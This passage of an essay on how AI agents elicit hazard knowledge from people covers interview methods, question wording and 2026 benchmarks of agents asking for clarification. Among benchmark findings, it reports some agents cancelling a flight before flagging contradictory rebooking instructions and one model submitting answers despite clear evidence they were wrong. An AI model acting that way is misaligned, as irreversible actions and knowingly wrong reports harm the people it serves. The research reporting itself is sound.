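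*78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Marvin was protesting against the threat to delivery workers, and that she planned to contest the charge and continue protesting. She was not protecting her own job. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) quotes her as saying she had thought she had "more rights than the robot did".

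People like Marvin have already refused to cooperate. An agent should stop at a safe distance from them, tell them how to reach a person at the company, and take another route if there is one. It should not try to charm them into helping. A deployer that regularly calls the police to clear a path may get its robots through, but the neighbours will probably be less willing to answer the robots' questions.

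An agent also cannot assume that anyone who blocks its way is protesting. Someone standing on the farm track with raised arms may dislike driverless vehicles, or may be the farmer trying to keep this one out of the stream. The vehicle should stop and ask what is wrong. If it gets no answer, it can still take the 10-unit detour.

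## How to ask so that people can say what they know

A farmer who is willing to talk to the vehicle may still unintentionally leave out what matters most. People who know a job or a place well tend to describe it incompletely, so the wording of a question affects how much the agent learns. Psychologists have long worked on elicitation, which means methods of questioning and observation that bring out what a person knows.

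### What experts leave out

After years of practice, people perform the steps of a skill without thinking about each one, so they skip steps when they explain it. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) report that experts often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions (*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*). This matters in surgery, where trainees rely on experts' descriptions.

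*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts left out when teaching an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed the experts and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps drawn up with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the 14 things a learner had to know, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

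The researchers also interviewed the experts. When they described the operation freely, they covered 20 of the 46 steps on average, or 44%. Structured questions raised the average to 31 steps, or 66%, which still left out 15. Three experts and one operation are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable. The list of steps also came from interviews, so it would not include anything that none of the surgeons could put into words, and the experts may have omitted more than these figures show.

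The experts left out decisions more often than actions. If the vehicle asks how people get across the culvert, the farmer may describe actions, such as keeping left and going slowly, but forget to mention first looking at the ground and deciding whether to cross.

People may also leave out knowledge that seems too informal to mention. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors that were visible. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., aircraft would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman notes that such a rule is valuable but would hardly be allowed in a formal procedure. The forecaster would be more likely to mention the tenth floor if asked about that morning's forecast than if asked how to forecast fog, which might well prompt an answer about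 humidity.

### Asking about one incident

In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks about particular events. Gary Klein and colleagues developed the method in the 1980s while studying officers who command firefighters. According to Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, experienced commanders seldom compare options. They recognise a fire as a familiar type, consider the most typical response first, and move on to another only if that one will not work. A commander asked to justify the choice in general terms may therefore give reasons that played no part in it. The interviewer instead goes over one real fire with the commander several times.

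The interviewer begins by choosing an incident where experience made a difference or someone made a mistake. The day the farmer pulled a trailer out of the stream would be ideal. The incident is usually from the past three months, although Klein and MacGregor found that people still remembered dramatic ones well a year or more later.

The person then tells the whole story while the interviewer listens and interrupts only to clear something up. Klein and MacGregor report that this made the fire officers more cooperative, because the interviewer was not interrogating them. Telling the whole story also lets people mention things the interviewer would not have known to ask about.

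Next, the interviewer and the person build a timeline of what happened, in what order and for how long. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from a US health research agency, recommends including what the person noticed and thought as well as physical events. A timeline exposes gaps that the interviewer can ask about. For example, if the farmer's trailer is on the track at one moment and in the water at the next, the interviewer can ask what happened in between.

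The interviewer then works through the timeline and asks about cues and choices. What did the person see or hear that changed their view of the situation? What else could they have done? What did they wish they had known? Did it remind them of an earlier case? In the firefighter study, one officer judged a fire's heat by the colour of its smoke. Another moved a crowd back after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away. The farmer might recall that the grass along the edge had started to sag before the trailer went in.

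The last questions are about novices. Klein and MacGregor asked how a less experienced officer might have behaved and where mistakes were most likely. This helps because experts no longer notice what has become obvious to them, but they can easily imagine someone else getting it wrong. An agent on its first visit to a site is also a novice, so the answer may describe a mistake it is about to make.

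Klein's group used the method with tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others. They collected cues from paramedics for recognising heart attack victims even before the standard symptoms appeared, and these cues became the basis for a training video. But Klein and MacGregor admit that cues were especially hard to get for quick decisions based on recognition. Their evidence for the method is also largely their own experience with it. They report that interviewees were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the finished account, but an accurate account can still leave a lot out.

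### Shorter interviews and fuller memories

Few organisations have time for interviews like these. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes a shorter method of three interviews, designed for people who write training courses for the US Navy.

The interviewer first asks the expert to divide the task into three to six steps and say which need judgement, so that the later interviews can concentrate on those. In the second interview, the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for examples of different kinds of expertise, such as noticing what others miss, improvising, and coping with unreliable equipment. For each example, the expert explains which cues they used and why a newcomer would find it hard. A fire officer, for instance, explained that when rescuers cannot see, they stop, hold their breath and listen for victims. Newcomers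 hear their own breathing apparatus and do not know what other sounds to listen for. In the third interview, the expert works through a difficult scenario and comments on each event. The scenario can be on paper, since Militello and colleagues found that realism mattered surprisingly little.

In an evaluation by the method's developers, graduate students trained in short workshops could use it to produce accurate teaching materials. An agent could borrow parts of it. One of Hoffman's questions for the knowledge audit is about times when the data or equipment pointed one way and the person's judgement another. At the culvert, the agent could ask "When has the map been wrong about this track?" to learn what the record lacks. Before deleting a database, a software agent could use its own plan as the scenario, showing the engineers each step and asking them where the plan would go wrong.

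Psychologists developed the cognitive interview for police to help eyewitnesses remember more. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again, recall the weather and their own mood, and report everything, however trivial. The interviewer may then ask them to tell the story in a different order or describe what someone standing elsewhere would have seen.

Across 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, people gave more correct details in cognitive interviews than in standard ones. The effect was 0.87 standard deviations, so a typical person in a cognitive interview gave more correct details than about 80% of people in standard ones. Errors also increased, but by much less (0.28 standard deviations). The share of details that were correct was almost the same, at 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in standard ones.

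Even so, an agent may end up with more false details. For example, a standard interview that yields 50 details at 82% accuracy gives 41 correct and 9 wrong, while a cognitive interview that yields 80 at 85% accuracy gives 68 correct and 12 wrong. People may be reporting things they would otherwise have been too unsure to mention, so the agent should ask which details they are sure of. It should also record doubtful details as doubtful, because "I think there was a drain there" can easily end up in a hazard database as a confirmed drain.

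Witnesses often recall new details in a second interview, with little loss of accuracy, and the number of correct details did not depend on whether the same person conducted both. If the farmer agrees, the deployer could therefore phone the next day and learn something that the vehicle did not. These experiments tested memory for events, so they are good evidence about how to ask what happened to the trailer, but weaker evidence about how to ask what wet ground looks like.

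### Why "is it safe?" invites a yes

An open question lets people answer in their own words, as in "What is this track like after rain?" A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, as in "Does the edge give way?" A leading question hints at the answer the questioner expects or wants, as in "The track is open, isn't it?"

"Is it safe?" is a closed question, and it is slightly leading when a vehicle waiting to cross asks it. The farmer can tell that "yes" would let the vehicle get on with its delivery, and "yes" is also the quickest and politest way to end a conversation with a stranger. "Safe" is also vague. The farmer may be thinking of a tractor driven by someone who knows to keep left, and may sincerely say yes to a vehicle that will drive down the middle. The farmer can also say "yes" without recalling anything about the track, but has to think about it when asked what it is like.

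Bad wording can make the conversation worthless. Suppose the farmer knows whether the culvert will hold and always says so when it will, but wrongly agrees that it is safe in a share q of the cases where it will fail. A vehicle that trusts the answer then has an expected loss of 0.02 × (1,000q + 10(1 − q)), and the answer is worth 9.8 − 19.8q. Each 10-point rise in q lowers that value by about 2 units, the same amount that is lost by asking the question. If q is 10%, the answer is worth 7.8 units. At 40% it is worth about 1.9, which is less than the 2 units lost by asking, and at 50% the vehicle would do better to ignore the farmer and go round.

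Some people do the opposite and say no, so that nobody can blame them later. The wording of a question can encourage this too. "What is wrong with this track?" presumes a fault, so the farmer may mention a pothole. At the culvert, a false warning is the less harmful error, because it only sends the vehicle on the 10-unit detour it would have taken without asking. If some bias in the wording is unavoidable, it should be slight and favour reporting hazards. If every farmer names some danger whatever the state of the track, the vehicle will always take the detour and gain nothing by asking.

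Closed questions are still useful once the farmer has described the problem. The vehicle can then ask "So it is the downstream edge?" to check that it has understood. It should not start with a closed question, because a farmer who is asked to choose between the left and right edges may never mention that the pipe is blocked.

### When to ask for a sketch, a walk or a demonstration

A sketch helps when the answer depends on position. Klein and MacGregor almost always found it necessary to let people draw a map and describe events on it. The vehicle could show the farmer its camera picture and ask them to draw a line around the soft ground, which is harder to misread than "that side". An engineer could draw which programs depend on a database, including those missing from the official diagram.

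Walking the route helps when people need to see a place to remember what they know about it. Someone in a kitchen may not think of the drain that crosses the track, but will probably mention it when they get there. Mine surveyors use guided visits for the same purpose, with the informant stopping short of the danger. A walk takes far longer than a sketch, so in the culvert case it makes sense only for a deployer's employee preparing a regular route.

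Asking for a demonstration works well when the knowledge is about how to do something. The surgeons explained this kind of knowledge worst, and a trainee who watched their hands could see some of what they left out. But a silent demonstration doesn't show why the person chose one action over another. A software agent could watch an engineer clean up one database, then ask about every point where the engineer paused or checked something. It should not ask the farmer to demonstrate a crossing.

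### Learning from what people have already done

People also reveal what they know through the condition they leave a place in. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for robots that enter a space where people have been acting for some time. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have presumably been walking around it. A robot can infer, without being told, that they want it unbroken.

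For each set of preferences that people might have, the robot estimates how likely people with those preferences would be to leave the room as it is now, then favours the preferences that make the present state likely. Suppose ten sets of tyre tracks cross the culvert and all keep to the left. If drivers had no preference and each chose a side at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. If they were all avoiding the right-hand edge, it would be close to certain.

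This calculation overstates the evidence because drivers follow one another's ruts, so one driver's habit may explain all ten tracks. The tracks also do not show why people keep left, so the vehicle should ask the farmer, "Everyone seems to keep left here. Why?" This question is open and about something the farmer can see but may never have thought to mention.

With enough examples, an AI system may be able to describe expertise better than the experts can, at least in some respects. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on maths tutors' replies to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their account into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model, 320 conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake,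 and had it write its own guide to how the experts think.

They then gave the guides to people with no experience of tutoring maths, about 90 in each group, and scored their replies from 0 to 10. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide based on the experts' own account, the gap was 0.43 points. With the model's guide, the novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference too small to mean anything. When the model wrote its guide without seeing any conversations, the novices did no better than with the guide based on the experts' account, so the model's better result came from seeing the examples.

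Most of the gain was in tone. The first step in the model's guide was to acknowledge the child's effort, which is easy to do, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of many options. Novices with the model's guide wrote more caring replies than novices with the experts' guide, but not significantly more useful ones. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, and its rankings agreed fairly well with those of experienced tutors overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The experiment shows that experts do things they leave out of their explanations, but not that a model can find the omissions that matter for safety.

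The method also needs data, because guides based on only one to three conversations were unreliable. The agent at the pumping station could collect enough examples over several months, but the vehicle could not, because it meets the farmer only once. An older, weaker model did not benefit from examples.

### AI systems as interviewers

Militello and colleagues wondered in 1997 whether part of an expert interview could be automated. Eyewitness research is somewhat encouraging, because witnesses who complete a written version of the cognitive interview on their own also report more correct details, though usually more errors too. The benefit therefore does not depend on a skilled human interviewer.

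Language models can also ask follow-up questions. Zuin and colleagues built an agent that does this, but so far it has mainly questioned simulated employees. Cho and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind left open whether the knowledge collected helps people make decisions. A long transcript that satisfies the employee can still lack the fact that would have prevented an accident.

Real employees may also be unwilling to talk, for reasons that better wording will not remove. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, reports a four-year study of a large fashion company where developers were building AI tools. The developers needed the knowledge of supply-chain staff, store managers and finance managers, but could not order them to share it. The study compares two projects by the same developers, who obtained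 the expertise they needed in only one of them, so their skill at asking questions does not easily explain the difference.

The developers did better when responsibility for the matter was clear, the task was central to the experts' jobs, and the experts all did it in much the same way. Without these conditions, the experts were harder to identify and their knowledge was spread across more people. An AI interviewer would have the same trouble. It can ask a hundred store managers as easily as one, but if each does the job differently, it will collect a hundred partial answers and still have to work out which of them applies.

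### Five questions for the farmer

The vehicle at the culvert can use a very short version of these methods. It first says what it is, how much it weighs and that it wants to cross, so that the farmer does not imagine a tractor or a person on foot. It then asks:

1. **"What is this track like after two days of rain?"** The question is open, so "yes" is not an answer. It mentions the rain because the farmer may otherwise describe the track on an ordinary day.
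2. **"When did someone last have trouble here, and what happened?"** This asks for an incident, as the critical decision method does, and should bring out the trailer. It leans towards the hazard, but a farmer who knows of no trouble can easily say so.
3. **"Can you point to the place from where you are, or mark it on this picture?"** Words such as "the far side" are ambiguous. "From where you are" keeps the farmer off the weak edge.
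4. **"What would a driver who is new here get wrong?"** The farmer may keep left without thinking about it and would then not mention it in answer to the other questions.
5. **"Would you take a loaded trailer across now, and what would you check first?"** This is the only question that asks for a verdict. It comes last, after the farmer has thought about the hazard, and it names a definite load in place of the vague word "safe". The second half asks for the decision step that experts tend to leave out, and may give the vehicle something it can check with its own camera.

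Nobody has tested this script. A deployer should try it on real farmers and compare it with "Is it safe?" at culverts whose condition an inspector has checked. The vehicle doesn't need to ask all five questions every time. If the farmer answers the first by saying the whole culvert washed out this morning, the vehicle should thank the farmer and take another route.

With small changes, the script works for software. An agent about to delete a database could ask an engineer what would stop working if it disappeared tonight, when someone last deleted one like it, and what a new colleague would get wrong.

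If the farmer is driving past and has only ten seconds, the vehicle should show its introduction on its screen and ask only, "What could go wrong if I cross here now?" That takes about three seconds to say, which leaves seven for the answer. The second question can be dropped because a farmer with a story about a trailer will probably start with it. The third can be dropped because people tend to point while they talk, provided the vehicle's camera is recording. Dropping the fourth and fifth is a real loss, because the vehicle won't find out about habits the farmer takes for granted or how to check the ground. Asking "Is it safe?" instead would save another two seconds, but the farmer would very likely call out "yes" and drive on.

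## How well current agents ask, and how they can be trained

The five questions for the farmer help only if the agent recognises that it should ask. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents built on large language models recognise this without being told, mostly in office and software work. Two of the groups also trained models to ask better questions.

### Planning with facts missing

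*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and rostering nurses. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, while an operator knows a few facts that are missing or wrong in the records. The agent can question the operator, who may send up to 15 messages, and then submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice.

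The hidden facts resemble the gaps in the vehicle's map. They might be an unwritten standing rule, a truck that broke down that morning, or a certificate that a clerk failed to update. But no operator in Ask2Decide has a reason to withhold information, whereas a farmer might keep quiet for fear of a repair bill.

Some hidden facts change the best plan and others make no difference. To measure this, Tang and colleagues give every plan a loss between 0 and 1. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1, and any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, capped at 1. They then compare two versions of the problem, one with the hidden fact and one without it. The fact's regret is the loss of the safest plan, meaning the plan whose worse result across the two versions is least bad:

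regret = min over plans x of max{loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact}

If the same plan is best in both versions, the regret is zero and asking about the fact cannot improve the decision. (Plaut, Zhu and Russell's proof uses "regret" for a different quantity.)

The same idea applies to the culvert if we measure regret as the units lost compared with the best choice. Crossing loses nothing if the culvert holds and 990 units if it fails. The detour loses 10 units if the culvert holds and nothing if it fails. The detour has the smaller worst-case loss, so the regret is 10 units, close to the 9.8 that an answer is worth at a 2% risk. But regret ignores probability, so it would still be 10 at a 0.1% risk, where an answer is worth only 0.99. An agent can use regret to identify which facts might change its decision, but not which of them are likely enough to be worth asking about.

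A fact's regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, two vehicles give people door-to-door rides. In the records, the first vehicle can return at 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records and 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of zero for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. After each answer, an agent therefore has to reconsider what to ask next.

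Many of the useful facts have look-alikes, which sound just as important but don't affect which plan is best. For example, the same plan is best whether or not the second vehicle must be back by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything will learn useful facts and look-alikes equally often, while one that thinks about its plan should learn more of the useful ones.

Tang and colleagues tested four models. The last two columns below give the share of facts each model had learned before submitting its first plan.

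| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable | Useful facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every hidden fact at the start, their first plans were unworkable on only 5% to 28% of tasks. They could mostly solve the problems once they had these facts, but they did not find them out themselves.

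Excluding GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing, the models learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. This slight preference for useful facts is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals are 42% to 63% for useful facts and 30% to 53% for look-alikes. The preference disappeared on a group of 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the look-alikes. The difference between planning with and without the hidden facts is much too large to be due to chance.

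### When people say only that a plan is wrong

Researchers usually test agents like these with a language model playing the user, because people are slow and expensive. Tang and colleagues checked how much this matters by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. People's replies were also shorter, averaging 24 characters against the simulated operator's 35.

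Earlier comparisons cited by Tang and colleagues found that simulated users are wordier, more polite and more cooperative than real ones. A person asked to accept or reject a plan may also feel that "no, that won't work" is a complete answer, whereas a language model tends to explain why. The participants had the facts on screen, with an optional tool that pointed to the relevant one. An expert who has to recall the fact while doing something else might leave it out even more often.

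An agent tested only with a simulated operator therefore gets more help correcting its mistakes than it would from people. But in the same study, first plans were unworkable more often with the simulated operator (49% of runs) than with people (33% of sessions). Tang and colleagues built a second simulated operator that imitates how people reply, including how often they leave out the correcting fact, and used it for the results in the table.

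The rejections themselves helped the agents a lot. GLM-5.3 Flash's share of unworkable plans fell from 98% to 58%, largely because the operator told it that its plans were wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore judge how well a model asks by its first plan. The first plan is also the one that matters at the culvert, because it is too late to revise it once the vehicle is in the stream.

A bare "no" can still help the vehicle if it announces its plan before moving. If it tells the farmer that it is about to cross on the left, "no" is enough to send it round by road. A software agent may not have such an easy alternative when an engineer says "no". It should ask what is wrong, because its next plan could fail for the same reason.

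### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent may not know what is missing until it has started. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation on 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. In one database task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick they must be. The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies the missing information only if the question targets one of the annotators' gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

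The score for question quality, called Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which only four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks only one question, which resolves one of the five gaps, also scores badly, at 33%.

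Four models, all since superseded (GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the information. They solved 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. GPT-5.5, added later, reached 29%. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from May, still reported a ceiling of around 30%.

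This fall is partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 50% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 6% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on about 18% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 49% of the gaps and solved 24% of the tasks. The low pass rates could therefore reflect mediocre questioning rather than a complete inability to tell when to ask. But a vehicle on a site with several separate hazards would also fail if it missed any one of them.

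Exploring helped the agents notice gaps. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could look through the data, but only 11% when it had the written request alone. An agent should therefore look around before it asks, if looking does no harm. The vehicle can inspect the culvert from the bank, but it should not test the edge by driving onto it.

The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked few questions and kept working from wrong beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. An agent can apparently notice a problem without acting on it, so improving only its sense of its own uncertainty may not lead to more useful questions.

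### Agents that rarely ask, or notice too late

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use a web browser on someone's behalf. Language models played 44 users, who restated 74 tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. Across nine agents, average task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the users' versions.

The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but rarely did. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. The other seven agents asked in fewer than 5% of runs, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, never asked. Agents asked more often on tasks such as sending an email or booking a room, but largely because the user had told them to check first. They asked a question in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review the result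 beforehand, and in 16% of the runs where the user just wanted it done.

Only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement.

Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. The completion rate for users' requests barely changed, from 43% to 42%. On tasks such as booking and messaging, where the original instructions were already complete, it fell from 58% to 47%. The simulated users had answered with constraints that were not in the task, such as a year for which the website had no data. Real users might not do this, so the fall may be due more to the simulation than to asking. The result is still a warning for deployers who rely on triggers such as a first visit, because a trigger can make an agent ask without improving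 its question.

Other agents notice the problem only after they have acted. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which is almost identical but has a problem such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

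The agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only called for a report. On tasks where they should have held back, they did so in 63% of replies if the task involved a change and 62% if it didn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 74% of the cases where the problem emerged during the work and an agent failed to hold back, the agent had already seen the evidence.

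Newer models may do better, but these results support listing the irreversible steps in ordinary code, so that the safeguard does not depend on the agent's caution. The code could block the cancellation until the agent has confirmed a seat on another flight.

### Rewards for good questions

Researchers have begun using reinforcement learning to train models to ask questions. This method makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues used it to train the language model Qwen3 32B. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a listed gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also earned a final reward of up to 1 point, equal to the share of gaps it had found. The rewards for single questions encourage the model to avoid wasted questions, and the final reward encourages it to find every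 gap.

A larger penalty means a question must be more likely to succeed to be worth asking. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. With a penalty of 0.1, a question is worth asking if its chance of success is above 0.1 ÷ (0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%. With a penalty of 0.3, the threshold rises to about 35%. A deployer could set a higher penalty where the people who answer are busy.

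Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new ones. Its questions became more precise, it found more of the gaps, and it solved more tasks. Training only on database queries also improved its questions about software repairs, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller. They conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone.

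Another possible explanation is that the model partly learned that something is always missing and that this simulated person rewards narrow questions. Both kinds of task used the same simulated person and always contained three to five gaps. Tests on complete tasks, where the model should ask no questions, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded questions according to how much the answers taught the model. They trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to watch another agent handle customer-service requests. After each step, the small model decides whether to ask the customer something. The researchers know the customer's true goal, so they can measure how probable the small model considers it before and after the answer:

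reward = [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)] ÷ length of the goal

The length is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the description of the goal. If the typical probability of each token rises from 50% to 58%, the reward is ln(0.58 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.15, roughly the model's average after 200 training steps. Staying silent earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less than zero. The simulated customer gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so that the model could not earn rewards by asking vague ones.

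Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained model asked 2.6 questions and lowered success slightly, to 23%. The training used only retail tasks, but the gain was larger on airline tasks (5.4 percentage points) than on new retail tasks (1.4 points). There were only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three extra successes per agent. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the skill transfers.

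Subtracting the first probability matters because otherwise a model can earn credit for what it already knew. In tests with one of the agents, the success rate was 17.8% with the full reward, 15.4% when the agent asked nothing, and only 12.8% when Deng and colleagues rewarded just the probability after the answer.

An answer can be informative without changing the best decision. In one Ask2Decide task, the agent blends ingredients for sweets. The true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, while the true price of maltose changes the best blend. An agent rewarded for information alone could earn credit for learning either price, while one rewarded based on regret would earn credit only for learning the price of maltose. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents could rank their questions by regret, but they have not yet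 tested this.

### From office tasks to physical sites

These results come from documents, databases and websites, so it is uncertain how well they apply to the culvert. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans had an average loss of 0.18 on the simplest Ask2Decide tasks, compared with 0.88 on the group of 17 larger tasks. The vehicle's task is also simple, with one track and one decision, so it should be fairly clear what to ask about. But a weak edge may be harder to notice than a gap in a database.

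The simulated people are also unusually good informants. They are always available, know the answer, and can give it in a sentence. None of them has tacit knowledge like the pump operator's.

A less obvious difference is that Ask2Decide forbids the open question a field interviewer would start with. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" produces nothing. The rule makes sense because the operator has a short list of hidden facts, which an agent could otherwise get with one question. But a farmer has no such list, and answers to open questions are usually incomplete, as the surgeons' descriptions were. A more realistic test would allow the open question but give only a partial answer, which the agent would have to follow up.

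The rule matters more when researchers use tests like these to train models. Trinh and colleagues' reward penalizes questions that are too broad, and Deng and colleagues' simulated customer gives nothing in return for generic ones. A model trained this way may learn to go straight to narrow questions. It might ask the farmer how wide the track is and never find out about the edge. "What is this track like after two days of rain?" names a specific object, so it might satisfy Ask2Decide's rule, but training could still discourage it.

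Robotics researchers' own scores for asking can have the opposite fault of discouraging questions altogether. *PACT* (2026) takes the share of steps at which a robot gives the right help and divides it by 1 plus the number of questions per step. If each culvert counts as one step, a vehicle that always crosses without asking is right 98% of the time and scores 0.98. A vehicle that asks once at every culvert and is always right scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Because the score treats all mistakes alike, the first vehicle scores higher even though it ends up in the stream at 2 of every 100 culverts.

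Several 2026 tests involve physical hazards, but the agent can generally discover them without an informant. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,632 examples based on visual scenes, and the possible responses include asking for clarification and calling a person. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), an agent is told to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. By definition, the agent must be able to recognize the danger from general knowledge and its view of the scene, which rules out a hazard that only a farmer knows about. *CAPSafe* (2026) has agents infer hazards from the properties of objects.

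Other studies involve real people but no hidden hazard. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors. They responded to its alerts and marked points on a map to guide it out of trouble. They needed to see the map but didn't need to know the place beforehand. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) notes that earlier studies of robots' requests for help had not tested how much the listener's knowledge of the scene matters.

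No 2026 test that combines physical hazards with real informants seems to have been published, although one could easily be missed among the many robotics papers. A deployer could run one without risking a vehicle. Agents would phone farmers who live near culverts that an inspector has checked, then choose a route on paper. The test could use the same losses for a failure, a detour and a question as for the delivery vehicle. At a 2% failure rate, 500 culverts would include only about ten unsafe ones, so the deployer should add more unsafe ones and correct for this when calculating the average loss.

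The inspector's findings could also be used for training, since both methods above need someone who knows the right answer. The reward could be the number of units the agent saves. An open question would then be rewarded according to how many units the information it brought out helped save.

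## Judging whether an informant is reliable

Unlike the simulated people in tests of agents, the farmer at the culvert may be mistaken, have a reason to hide the truth, or be repeating what a neighbour said. The vehicle must therefore decide how much the farmer's answer should change its estimate of the risk.

### Competence, honesty and independence

Competence is an informant's ability to detect the hazard, and honesty is their willingness to report what they believe. If the farmer notices 95% of culverts that are about to fail and reports 95% of those, the vehicle gets a warning in about 90% of the cases where it needs one (0.95 × 0.95), which is the farmer's hit rate. The false-alarm rate is how often the farmer warns about a culvert that would have held.

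Independence is about what an informant adds to the evidence the vehicle already has. Even a competent and honest neighbour adds nothing if they are only repeating what the farmer told them.

It helps to separate the reasons an informant may be unreliable, because the remedies differ. A promise of anonymity might improve the answer of a farmer who fears a repair bill, but it won't help a walker on holiday, who is probably honest but can't tell a weak edge from a sound one. The neighbour may be repeating what someone else said, so the vehicle needs to ask, "Did you see it yourself?"

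### Whether to trust by default

David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree we can learn from what others tell us and mainly dispute how and when.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views on when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, reasons that don't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to.

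Some reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that nobody has personally checked enough claims about history, medicine and biology to have such evidence, and that checking one person's word usually means relying on someone else's. Testimony may also be too varied to have one level of reliability, since people know more about their own taste in music than about politics.

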